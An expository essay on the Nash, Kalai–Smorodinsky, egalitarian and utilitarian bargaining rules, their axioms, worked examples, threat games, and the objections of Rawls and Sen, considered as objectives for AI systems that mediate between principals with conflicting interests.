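# Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions as objectives for AI that mediates between conflicting interests

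## The bargaining problem, the two solutions and the utilitarian sum

A bargaining problem arises when two or more parties could all gain from an agreement, want different agreements, and are each free to refuse. An employer and a trade union face one when they negotiate wages, and so do two states negotiating a tariff. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies rules that pick one agreement out of the many that would leave everyone better off. The two best known are the Nash solution, from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975).

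An AI system faces the same problem when it acts for several people or groups, called its principals, whose interests conflict. It may mediate a dispute, run a machine that two people own, or answer questions after training on feedback from groups that want different answers. Its designers need a rule for choosing among outcomes that favour different principals, and the usual rule is to choose the outcome with the largest sum of the principals' utilities. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions instead start from how much each principal gains over what it would get without an agreement. To use either solution, designers have to decide what "without an agreement" means and obtain utilities in a form that the solution can work with.

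### Utilities, the feasible set and the disagreement point

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the party prefers. Bargaining theory uses the kind that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. It also covers gambles, and the utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their utilities. A party's choices determine such a function only up to an affine rescaling, which means that if u describes the choices correctly, so does au + b, for any positive number a and any number b. The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If party 1 gains 3 and party 2 gains 5, we therefore can't tell who gained more unless something besides their choices provides a way to compare the two scales.

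Each possible agreement gives every party some utility, so with two parties it corresponds to a point on a plane. These points make up the feasible set. Theorists usually assume that this set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, because parties can agree to randomise. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot decide between the park and the cinema. If they agree to toss a coin, each gets the average of their utilities from the two outings.

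The disagreement point lists the utilities that the parties receive if they make no agreement. It is the only point in the feasible set that one party can impose alone, by walking away, because any agreement needs everyone's consent. A party would therefore refuse any outcome that leaves it below its disagreement utility. The ideal point lists the highest utility each party could get from any feasible outcome that leaves no other party below its disagreement utility. It is normally not feasible, because it would give every party its best outcome at once.

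The bargaining problem has a direct counterpart in reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy (a way of acting) from numerical rewards. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) equates the feasible set with the combinations of long-run reward that policies can achieve for the agents. The disagreement point is then the reward each agent would collect if cooperation failed. He writes that designers have to specify this reward but usually leave it implicit.

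Nash made the strong simplifying assumptions that the two bargainers are fully rational, equally skilled, and informed about each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, which excludes threats.

### Nash's axioms and the product of gains

Nash did not begin with a formula. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and then asked which rules meet them all. In the modern statement there are four:

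1. Pareto optimality: the rule never selects an outcome if some other feasible outcome would make one party better off and no party worse off.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the two parties leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point as they were, both parties receive the same utility.
3. Affine invariance: rescaling a party's utility function changes the numbers but not the agreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes drop out of the feasible set but the selected one is still available, the rule still selects it.

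Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the feasible outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities, d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement utilities, and neither party falls below its disagreement utility. With more parties, the product runs over all their gains.

The proof starts with the point in a convex feasible set where the Nash product is largest. By invariance, the utilities can be rescaled so that the disagreement point is (0,0) and this point is (1,1). After the rescaling, no feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, convexity would make the whole line segment from (1,1) to that point feasible, and a small step along it would raise the product above its maximum of 1. The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, so it fits inside a large square that is symmetric about the diagonal and has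 one side on that line. If the square were the feasible set, symmetry would require a point on the diagonal and Pareto optimality would require the highest one, which is (1,1). Since (1,1) is also in the actual feasible set, independence makes it the solution there too.

A designer who wants to give some principals more weight can drop the symmetry axiom. The remaining axioms allow a family of weighted Nash rules, which raise each party's gain to an exponent before multiplying the gains together. Kıbrıs describes these exponents as bargaining power.

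In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter goods and have no money. Each values a bundle at the sum of the values he places on the goods in it.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
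| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Under the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack the book, the whip, the ball and the bat, and Jack gives Bill the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. Bill values the ball at 2 and Jack values it at 1, so a rule that maximised the total gain would leave it with Bill. Giving it to Jack lowers the total from 18 to 17 but raises the product from 56 to 60, because Jack's gain is small and one more unit increases it by a large proportion. A worse problem with maximising the total is that it can leave Jack worse off than no trade at all. The whip, the bat and the hat are each worth the same to both men, so the total does not depend on who gets them. In one of the trades with the highest total, Jack gives up the pen, the toy, the knife and the hat for the book alone and loses 2 units.

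If both men could pay each other, and if each valued money in proportion to its amount, they would make whichever trade created the most value and use a payment to split the profit equally. The Nash solution and the utilitarian sum would then allocate the goods in the same way. Their allocations differ when the parties cannot compensate each other, or when the same amount of money means a great deal to one of them and little to the other.

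### The complaint of Kalai and Smorodinsky

Independence has drawn most of the criticism. Nash argued that if two people agree that a certain bargain is the fair one, they should be willing to promise each other not to consider some of the bargains they wouldn't have chosen anyway. William Thomson objected in 1994, in a passage quoted in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025). He asked why the compromise should not shift against a party when the options that disappear are mostly ones that favoured that party. In actual negotiations, people point to the good options they are giving up and expect something in return.

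Kalai and Smorodinsky make the complaint in the other direction, going from a smaller set to a larger one. Suppose the disagreement point is (0,0) and the feasible set is the convex hull of (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (0.75, 0.75), which is the smallest convex set containing those points. The situation is symmetric, and the Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose the feasible set grows to the convex hull of (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1, 0.7). For any positive utility party 1 gets, the most that party 2 can get has gone up. If party 1 gets 0.9, for example, party 2's maximum rises from 0.3 to 0.73. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), and party 2 drops from 0.75 to 0.70.

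This is less odd than it looks, because the Nash product increases whenever one party's gain rises by a larger factor than the other's falls. Starting from equal utilities of 0.77 on the new frontier, a move to (1, 0.7) raises party 1's gain by 30 per cent and lowers party 2's by about 9 per cent. Someone who accepts this kind of proportional comparison will accept the result, but someone who thinks party 2 should not end up worse off because its own prospects improved will reject it.

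Kalai and Smorodinsky took the second view. They kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and affine invariance, and replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom: if the feasible set grows while the other party's best possible utility stays the same, a party must not end up with less. Again exactly one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the efficient outcome at which

(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂),

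where a₁ and a₂ are the coordinates of the ideal point. Each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. On a diagram, the solution is the last feasible point on the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. Howard Raiffa had already described this rule in 1953. In the example above it selects (0.75, 0.75) for the smaller set and about (0.77, 0.77) for the larger one, so both parties benefit from the new options.

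The uniqueness proof resembles Nash's, but it uses a smaller set inside the feasible set instead of a square enclosing it. We can rescale utilities so that the disagreement point is (0,0) and the ideal point is (1,1). The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome then lies on the diagonal, at some point (t,t). The convex hull of (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (t,t) is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must select (t,t) there. The full feasible set contains this hull and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity each party gets at least t in the full set. Because (t,t) is efficient, neither can get more without the other getting less than t, so the rule must select (t,t) in the full set too.

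Together the two theorems imply that no rule can satisfy both independence and monotonicity while keeping the three shared axioms. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* calls reconciling the two principles "a serious challenge".

Kalai–Smorodinsky monotonicity is also narrower than the word suggests, since it applies only when the other party's ideal utility stays fixed. Suppose we add the point (2,0), which is very good for party 1 and worth nothing to party 2, to the first set, with its corner at (0.75, 0.75). Every earlier outcome is still available, but the ideal point is now (2,1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution becomes roughly (1.09, 0.55). Party 2 falls from 0.75 to 0.55 because party 1 gained an option that is not itself chosen. The Nash solution moves to (1, 0.6), so party 2 loses less under it in this case. The sensitivity to ideal utilities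 matters for any mediator that learns the options from the parties, because a party can gain by listing an outcome that is very good for itself.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a second difficulty when there are three parties. Suppose parties 1 and 2 divide one unit of utility between them, and party 3 can receive up to one unit without reducing what the others get. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1). The solution gives each party the same fraction of its ideal, and that fraction can be at most one half, so the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), even though party 3 could receive another half unit without affecting the others. A designer can fix this by raising party 3 further once the other two can rise no more, but the rule then loses its simple formula. The Nash solution gives (0.5, 0.5, 1) directly.

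The force of another argument for Nash's rule depends on what the rule is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes a positive reading, in which a bargaining rule predicts what negotiators will do, from a normative one, in which it advises them as an arbitrator would. Nash intended a prediction, and later work supports him. In Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers game of 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each rejection multiplies the pie's value by a factor δ of less than 1. When the players have the same δ and care only about the size of their share, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the pie, which is two thirds when δ is 0.5 and 50.25 per cent when δ is 0.99. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved in 1986 that the outcome of this game approaches the Nash solution as players become more patient. An AI mediator that proposes the Nash solution would thus save patient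 parties the trouble of haggling their way to it, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that outcome is fair.

### One pie under three rules

A small example shows how the two solutions differ from each other and from the utilitarian sum. Two parties divide a pie of size 1. Party 1 receives a share x and has utility x. Party 2 receives the rest and has utility √(1−x). The square root makes party 2 risk-averse. Party 2 values half the pie for certain at 0.71, but a coin toss for the whole pie at only 0.5. If the parties fail to agree, neither gets anything, so the disagreement point is (0,0) and the ideal point is (1,1). Garrido-Merchán works through this division, and Kıbrıs presents the same one, with the roles reversed, as a negotiation over tariffs.

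The Nash solution maximises x√(1−x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1−x) = x, so x = 2/3. Party 1 takes two thirds of the pie, and the utilities are 0.667 and 0.577.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its utility at the ideal point, so x = √(1−x). Squaring gives x² + x − 1 = 0, so both parties have utility x ≈ 0.618.

The sum x + √(1−x) is largest where a little more pie would add the same amount to either party's utility. Party 1 gains utility at a rate of 1 per unit of pie, and party 2 gains it at a rate of 1/(2√(1−x)). These rates are equal at x = 0.75, which leaves party 2 with a quarter of the pie.

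Multiplying party 2's utility function by 2 is an affine rescaling, so it does not change party 2's choices. The product x × 2√(1−x) still peaks at x = 2/3. Party 2's ideal utility doubles along with its actual utility, so the fractions in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule do not change either. (Garrido-Merchán's monograph mistakenly describes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as giving up this invariance, which is one of the four axioms that characterise the solution.) The utilitarian outcome does change, because the sum x + 2√(1−x) is largest at x = 0, which gives party 2 the whole pie. For any multiplier k up to 2, the sum gives party 2 a share of k²/4, so halving the multiplier from 1 to 0.5 would reduce party 2's share from a quarter to a sixteenth.

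The last variation returns to the original utilities but gives party 1 an outside option with a utility of 0.2 if talks fail. The Nash solution moves to x = 0.733 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to x = 0.694. In effect, party 1 first takes its 0.2, and the parties then divide the remaining 0.8 in the old proportions, with party 1 getting two thirds under Nash and 61.8 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky. The utilitarian sum is still largest at x = 0.75, because it does not depend on the disagreement point.

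| Party 1's share of the pie | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0.75 |
| Party 2's utility doubled | 0.667 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Party 1 has an outside option of 0.2 | 0.733 | 0.694 | 0.75 |

A mediator that ignores the disagreement point may propose outcomes that people reject. If party 1 had the outside option and party 2's utility were also on the doubled scale, maximizing the sum would still give party 1 nothing, and party 1 would leave. A designer can restrict the sum to outcomes that everyone would accept, as Kıbrıs points out, but the disagreement point then becomes a constraint.

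### The weighted sum inside the Nash solution

The contrast between a product and a sum is less sharp than it looks. On a convex feasible set, the Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which party i has the weight

1 / (uᵢ* − dᵢ),

where uᵢ* is the party's utility at the Nash solution. The proof is the step in Nash's argument at which no feasible point has rescaled utilities that add up to more than 2. Undo the rescaling and this becomes a statement about the original utilities, weighted by the reciprocals of the gains. In the pie example the weights are 1/0.667 = 1.5 for party 1 and 1/0.577 = 1.73 for party 2, and the maximum of 1.5x + 1.73√(1−x) does lie at x = 2/3.

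The weights explain how the rule behaves in the table. When party 2's utility doubles, its weight halves, and the two changes cancel. When party 1 acquires an outside option, its gain shrinks from 0.667 to 0.533 and its weight rises to 1.875. Party 2's weight rises proportionally less, to 1.94, so party 1 counts for relatively more. In general, a party that has gained little gets a large weight, so an extra unit for a party that has gained 1 counts ten times as much as an extra unit for a party that has gained 10. Taking logarithms shows the same thing, because it turns the product into a sum. Nakada and Nakamura write the rule's comparisons between outcomes as differences of logarithms.

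A designer cannot know these weights in advance, since they depend on the solution itself. Every efficient outcome on a convex set maximises some weighted sum, so having such weights is not special to the Nash solution. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome in the pie example, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 1.24. Even John Harsanyi's well-known argument for a sum of utilities leaves the weights open. A utilitarian therefore differs from a follower of Nash in how the weights are set. The utilitarian fixes them beforehand by comparing how much things matter to different people, whereas the Nash weights depend on the feasible set and the disagreement point and change whenever either of those changes.

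An AI system that uses the Nash solution to settle disputes one at a time can leave everyone worse off than one that settles them as a package. Suppose two parties are dividing two pies, and each party's utility is proportional to what it eats. The first pie is worth 10 to party 1 and 1 to party 2, and the second is worth 1 to party 1 and 10 to party 2. If a mediator applies the Nash solution to each pie separately, it splits both in half, and each party ends up with a utility of 5.5. If it applies the solution to both pies together, each party gets the pie it values more and a utility of 10. Maximizing a sum with equal, fixed weights gives (10, 10) either way, provided that the two utility scales are comparable. With the Nash solution, somebody therefore has to decide which disputes to settle together.

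The equivalence also needs convexity. Suppose there are three options, worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and lotteries are not allowed. The Nash solution is the compromise at (0.4, 0.4). No weighted sum selects it, because one of the two extreme options always scores higher.

### What invariance costs

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a division throughout bargaining theory between two views of utility. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which ignore the scale of utility, rest on the view that utilities are only numbers representing choices. The utilitarian sum belongs to the other view, that utilities measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

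The first view ignores how much more one party needs the pie than the other. Suppose party 2 is starving, and every slice matters a hundred times as much to it as to party 1. A utilitarian would multiply party 2's utility by 100 and give it the whole pie, but this multiplication doesn't change the division under Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. That also protects against exaggeration when the parties report their own utilities, because a party can't increase its share by claiming to care a hundred times as much. A mediator that uses the sum needs an independent way to tell real need from exaggeration, while one that uses Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky doesn't, but only because it treats the two alike.

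Attitudes to risk affect both solutions, because affine rescaling cannot turn a curved utility function into a straight one, and they work against the more cautious party. If party 2's utility is (1−x) raised to a power p, where a lower p means more caution, the Nash solution gives it a share of p/(1+p). A risk-neutral party 2, with p = 1, gets half the pie. With p = 1/2 it gets a third, and with p = 1/4 a fifth. The effect is smaller under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, where the corresponding shares are 0.5, 0.38 and 0.28. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that, under both solutions, a party does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Their result applies when the outcomes of agreements are certain. When agreements themselves carry risk, being more cautious can sometimes help a party.

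This is a plausible forecast of what happens when a cautious bargainer meets a less cautious one, but it is hard to defend as advice to an arbitrator. People are often cautious because they are poor and cannot afford to lose, and in those cases the rule gives less to the party with more at stake.

Invariance protects a mediator against parties that exaggerate the intensity of their preferences, but not against parties that understate their risk aversion. If party 2 hides its risk aversion by reporting a utility of 1−x, the Nash solution gives it half the pie instead of a third, and its true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71. Kıbrıs reports a general result from Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian (1979) that under the Nash solution, each party does best to report the least risk-averse version of its preferences, whatever the other party does. For a single divisible good, the outcome is an equal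 split.

A limitation of all these rules, including the utilitarian sum, is that they use no information beyond the feasible set and the disagreement point. Two conflicts with the same feasible set and disagreement point get the same answer, even if one is about an inheritance and the other about who may pollute a river. Theorists call this property welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that it has drawn criticism. Promises, property rights and past wrongs can affect the result only if somebody builds them into the utilities or the disagreement point.

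The egalitarian solution, which Kalai proposed in 1977, maximises the smallest gain over the disagreement point. With two parties this normally means equal gains. It lacks affine invariance but satisfies a stronger monotonicity axiom than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does, under which no party loses when the feasible set grows. When party 1 acquired the extravagant option at (2,0), party 2 was worse off under both of the other rules, but the egalitarian solution stays at (0.75, 0.75). In the pie example it coincides with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution at x = 0.618, because both parties have the same ideal utility. Doubling party 2's utility moves the egalitarian solution to x = 0.828. Party 2's share falls from 38 per cent to 17 per cent, since on the new scale it needs less pie to match party 1's gain. Under the sum, the same doubling gave party 2 the whole pie. Exaggerating its benefit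 therefore helps a party under the sum and hurts it under the egalitarian solution, so a designer who adopts either rule needs a unit of utility that means the same thing for every principal.

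## Two noisy neighbours: threats and the choice of disagreement point

Nash's 1950 bargaining solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both take the disagreement point as given. In many conflicts it isn't fixed, because the parties can make life worse for each other while they argue. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite chose such a case for his 1954 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, published as *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), he was the first professional philosopher to formally apply game theory to an ethical problem, and he thought it might transform his subject as statistics had transformed the social sciences.

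Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. They live next door, and each hears everything the other plays. On any evening there are four possible outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives each man's utilities for them on a scale from 0 for his worst outcome to 1 for his best.

| Outcome | Utility to Luke | Utility to Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
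| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

Each man would most like to play alone, and his second choice is to listen to the other. Luke would rather have silence than both instruments at once, and Matthew has the opposite preference.

In any efficient agreement, exactly one man plays each evening, so they only have to decide how to divide the evenings. If Matthew gets a fraction m of them, Luke's average utility is 1 − m/2 and Matthew's is 2/9 + 7m/9.

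### Braithwaite's division

Braithwaite wanted to give the two men equal gains, so he needed a common unit to measure them in. He based it on the strategies they could follow without an agreement. Each man has a cautious strategy, which guarantees him as much as possible whatever the other does. Luke's is to play on a random quarter of the evenings, which guarantees him an average of 3/8. Matthew's is to play on a random fifth, which guarantees him 1/5. Each man also has a hostile strategy, which minimizes the best result the other could achieve. Luke's is to play nine evenings in ten, and Matthew's is to play five in eight.

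The key assumption is that each man gains the same amount by switching from caution to hostility while the other stays cautious. On the scales in the table, the switch raises Luke's utility by 0.368 and Matthew's by 0.307. Six units of Luke's utility therefore count as much as five of Matthew's.

Braithwaite used the outcome in which both men play as the disagreement point. They end up there if each tries to get as far ahead of the other as he can, measured in the common unit. Equal gains from that point, in the same unit, give Matthew 26 evenings out of every 43 and Luke 17. Luke's utility rises from 0 to 0.70 and Matthew's from 0.11 to 0.69, a ratio of six to five between their gains.

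This is the egalitarian solution with a unit derived from the neighbours' own utilities. Doubling all of Luke's numbers would double the unit as well and leave the division unchanged, so the rule avoids the egalitarian solution's usual sensitivity to scale. It is less clear why the neighbours should accept the unit. Braithwaite defended it with an analogy between their situation and the geometry of a parabola, but Luke might reasonably ask why that analogy justifies giving him fewer evenings.

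The choice of disagreement point matters even more. If we keep the same unit but measure gains from a baseline of silence, Matthew gets 17 evenings and Luke gets 26, which reverses the split.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also favour Matthew when gains are measured from the din. Even if Luke never played again, he would get half of his largest possible gain, because the din would end and he quite likes listening to the trumpet on its own. Matthew suffers less from the din, and without any evenings of his own he would get only an eighth of his largest possible gain. To make these fractions equal, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Matthew 64 per cent of the evenings. The Nash solution gives him 93 per cent, because it compares proportional changes in the two gains. Under both solutions, Luke gives up more evenings than Matthew to end the din because it bothers him more.

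The utilitarian sum, which ignores the starting point, gives Matthew every evening on the scales in the table.

### Where to measure from

The most obvious disagreement point is the status quo. A mediator has the advantage of being able to observe it, but it depends on whatever led to it. If both men have been playing every evening, gains are measured from the noise of both playing at once. If a landlord has banned music, they are measured from silence, which improves Luke's position even though nobody's tastes have changed.

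A second possibility is to use each party's security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. *Bargaining*, a set of lecture notes, turns any two-player game into a bargaining problem this way. In its worked example, one player can guarantee 15/7 and the other 2, and the Nash solution gives them 25/7 and 24/7. Luke's security level is the 3/8 he gets from his cautious strategy, and Matthew's is 1/5. Security levels don't depend on history or on anyone's announcements, but using them means assuming the worst about the other side, since they leave out what Matthew would have to give up to hold Luke down to 3/8.

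The mediator could instead predict what the parties would actually do without an agreement. Game theorists usually predict a Nash equilibrium (distinct from the Nash bargaining solution), a set of strategies at which no party can do better by changing only its own. The neighbours have three equilibria. In one, Matthew always plays and Luke listens, and in another they swap roles. Both are efficient, so using either as the disagreement point would leave nothing to bargain over. In the third, both men randomise and get 3/8 and 1/5, the same as their security levels. However, the cautious strategies leave the building silent on 60 per cent of evenings, whereas in the random equilibrium both men play at once on 56 per cent.

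The table gives Matthew's share of the evenings from each starting point.

| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal gains in Braithwaite's unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play | 93% | 64% | 60% |
| Neither plays | 69% | 56% | 40% |
| Security levels, or the random equilibrium | 61% | 55% | 42% |
| Equilibrium in which Matthew plays alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium in which Luke plays alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

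Matthew gets more than half under both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky even when gains are measured from silence, his worst outcome. His preference for din over silence therefore only partly explains his advantage. The rest comes from how much each man values listening to the other. An evening of trumpet gives Luke half of his best utility, while an evening of piano gives Matthew only two ninths of his, so on these scales Luke loses less by giving up an evening.

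Using an equilibrium as the disagreement point can create another problem when there are three or more parties. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies compromises between agents that cannot communicate or enforce an agreement, and shows that two parties who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. As a result, in some cases no compromise can both make everyone better off than at the equilibrium and keep every subgroup from wanting to leave. He considers this a strong argument against using the equilibrium.

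The theory does not determine which of these candidates to use, so the designer of an AI mediator has to pick one. The data is often little help, because a record of which outcomes people prefer does not show what they would get without an agreement.

### Nash's threat game

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which Nash published three years after his first paper on bargaining, extends the theory to situations in which threats matter. Each party first commits to a threat, the strategy it will carry out if talks fail. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then get the Nash solution measured from that point. Each party knows this, so it chooses the threat that will lead to the best final agreement for itself, which may be a threat it would hate to carry out.

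Each neighbour does better by threatening to play, whatever the other threatens. If Matthew threatens to play every evening, Luke gets 7 per cent of the evenings by threatening to play too. If Luke threatens silence instead, the disagreement point is Matthew playing in peace, and Luke gets no evenings. If Matthew threatens silence, Luke gets all the evenings by threatening to play, but only 31 per cent by threatening silence. The same reasoning applies to Matthew. When Luke threatens to play, Matthew gets 93 per cent of the evenings if he also threatens to play and none if he threatens silence. The threat game therefore ends with both men threatening to play, and the disagreement point is the one Braithwaite used.

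Neither man would want to carry out this threat. If Luke is already at the piano, Matthew gets 1/9 by playing over him and 2/9 by listening. If Matthew is already playing, Luke gets 0 by joining in and 1/2 by listening. Both playing at once is therefore not an equilibrium, and the threat game needs commitment because a threat has little effect if the man who made it can back out.

A simpler example shows how much a party can gain by making a threat. Two parties divide 10 units, each party's utility equals its share, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each party 5. Then party 1 finds a way to commit itself to an outcome of (−1, −4) if talks fail, so that it would lose 1 unit and party 2 would lose 4.

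Under the Nash solution, both parties get the same gain over the disagreement point. The distance from −5, the sum of the two disagreement utilities, to 10 is 15, so each party gains 7.5. Party 1 ends up with 6.5 and party 2 with 3.5. In general, party 1 receives

5 + (d₁ − d₂)/2,

as long as this lies between 0 and 10. A threat pays whenever it would hurt the other side more than it hurts the party making it, and each unit of difference is worth half a unit of the pie. (The coco value, a later rule for parties who can pay each other, has the same form.)

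The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution responds less to the threat. Party 1's largest possible gain is now 11, from −1 to 10, and party 2's is 14, from −4 to 10. Each gets 60 per cent of its largest gain, which leaves party 1 with a utility of 5.6 and party 2 with 4.4. The threat lowers party 2's starting point, but it also increases party 2's largest possible gain, which offsets much of the damage. The sum of utilities is 10 for every division, with or without the threat. A mediator that uses the sum therefore needs some other way to choose a division, and the threat gives it no reason to change that choice.

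| Division of 10 units | Disagreement at (0, 0) | Disagreement at (−1, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5 and 5 | 6.5 and 3.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5 and 5 | 5.6 and 4.4 |
| Sum | Any division | Any division |

Whether Kalai–Smorodinsky is safer than Nash against threats depends on the shape of the feasible set. In the example, no agreement can leave a party with less than 0. If the parties could also pay each other out of their own pockets, party 1's best outcome would give it 14 and leave party 2 at −4, and party 2's best outcome would give it 11. Each could then gain up to 15 over the disagreement point, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would be 6.5 and 3.5, the same as the Nash solution. In the earlier pie example, party 1's outside option raised its share slightly more under Kalai–Smorodinsky than under Nash.

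Party 2 may be able to threaten as well. Suppose it can commit to (−4, −1) if the talks fail, and that failure leaves the parties at (−5, −5) if both have made threats. Each party does better by threatening, whatever the other does. When both threaten, the Nash solution is 5 and 5 again, but each now loses 5 units if the talks fail. If preparing a threat costs half a unit, the mediator's rule gives each party a reason to spend it, and both end up with 4.5 instead of 5.

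A threat can also leave its target worse off than if bargaining had never been possible, as Treutlein shows for the Nash solution with threats. Suppose that without an agreement, the two parties in the example would settle into an equilibrium worth 4 to each. With that equilibrium as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives each party 5. But if party 1 can commit to (−1, −4) as the disagreement point instead, party 2 gets 3.5, which is less than the 4 it would have had without bargaining.

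The weak spot in Nash's model is enforcement, because something has to make party 1 carry out a threat that hurts it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give the threat game a firmer foundation and extend it to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, where enforcement is much less of a problem. This strengthens the threat game as a prediction, but it also means that parties who expect to meet again, as neighbours do, have more to fear from threats.

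### Rawls and Sen on threats as a basis for fairness

Rawls (1999, first published 1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, gives Braithwaite's division as an example of what goes wrong when philosophers base fairness on bargaining theory. Matthew gets more evenings because he minds the din less than silence, and if Luke had that preference instead, Luke would have the advantage. Rawls concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He points out that trial by combat also orders competing claims, and that people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning. A principle of justice should therefore rank claims by features of people that don't depend on their power to intimidate.

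He then makes the example more extreme by supposing that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Matthew may now drum whenever he likes. If both play when talks fail, Matthew already has his best outcome at the disagreement point, and no agreement can leave him with less. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky would therefore both give him every evening, as would any other rule that lets no party fall below its disagreement utility. If gains were measured from silence instead, and Luke's utilities stayed as they were in the first table, Matthew would get 83 per cent of the evenings under Nash and 62.5 per cent under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

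Rawls argues that the analysis lacks a morally acceptable status quo. His own theory supplies one with the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose the principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, their talents or even their tastes. The original position also has a disagreement point, which he identifies with general egoism, where everyone pursues their own interests. But nobody behind the veil knows whether they would do well or badly there, so nobody can use it as leverage. In a later book, quoted in Otsuka's (2025) *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls extends the complaint beyond threats, to political power, wealth and native endowment.

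In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen objects to the Nash solution itself. It may well predict the bargain that people will strike, but that does not make the bargain just. Suppose a day's work produces goods worth 100, both sides value money in proportion to its amount, and the worker can get 40 a day in benefits if talks fail. The employer has nobody else to hire. Both Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky set the wage at 70. If the worker loses the benefits and the employer finds another applicant, with whom it could make a profit of 80, both rules set the wage at 10. The work is the same, and each side still gets an equal share of the gain from agreement. The wage is lower because failed talks would now leave the worker with nothing and the employer with 80.

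Sen's objection applies even without threats, as in the wage example. A disagreement point can be unfair simply because one side is poor. Some philosophers keep the Nash solution but add a minimum below which nobody may fall, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Moehler's version of this. The minimum would prevent the worst wages, and it would bring in a moral standard from outside the bargaining problem, which Rawls said the theory needed.

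### Would a powerful party accept a fair mediator?

The usual reply is that parties keep their power even if a mediator ignores it. A party that can do better without the mediator will walk away, and a fair proposal helps no one if it is rejected. Many ordinary institutions, including wage bargaining, already let power influence the result.

This reply is right about outside options. If party 1 in the 10-unit example has another partner who will give it 6, it will refuse an even split, so the mediator has to offer it at least 6. The mediator can treat the 6 as a floor and propose 6 for party 1 and 4 for the other party, or treat it as the disagreement point and propose 8 and 2. Party 1 prefers the second proposal, but it has no reason to reject an offer slightly above 6.

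The reply is much weaker when the power consists of threats. Party 1's threat leaves it with −1, so it gains 6 by accepting an equal split. The neighbours' case is even clearer. If both men play, Matthew gets 1/9 and Luke gets 0. Under any division of the evenings, Matthew gets at least 2/9, even if he is given none of them, and Luke gets at least 1/2. Each would accept any division the mediator proposed rather than have both men play, so the need for acceptance doesn't support 93 per cent, 64 per cent or any other figure.

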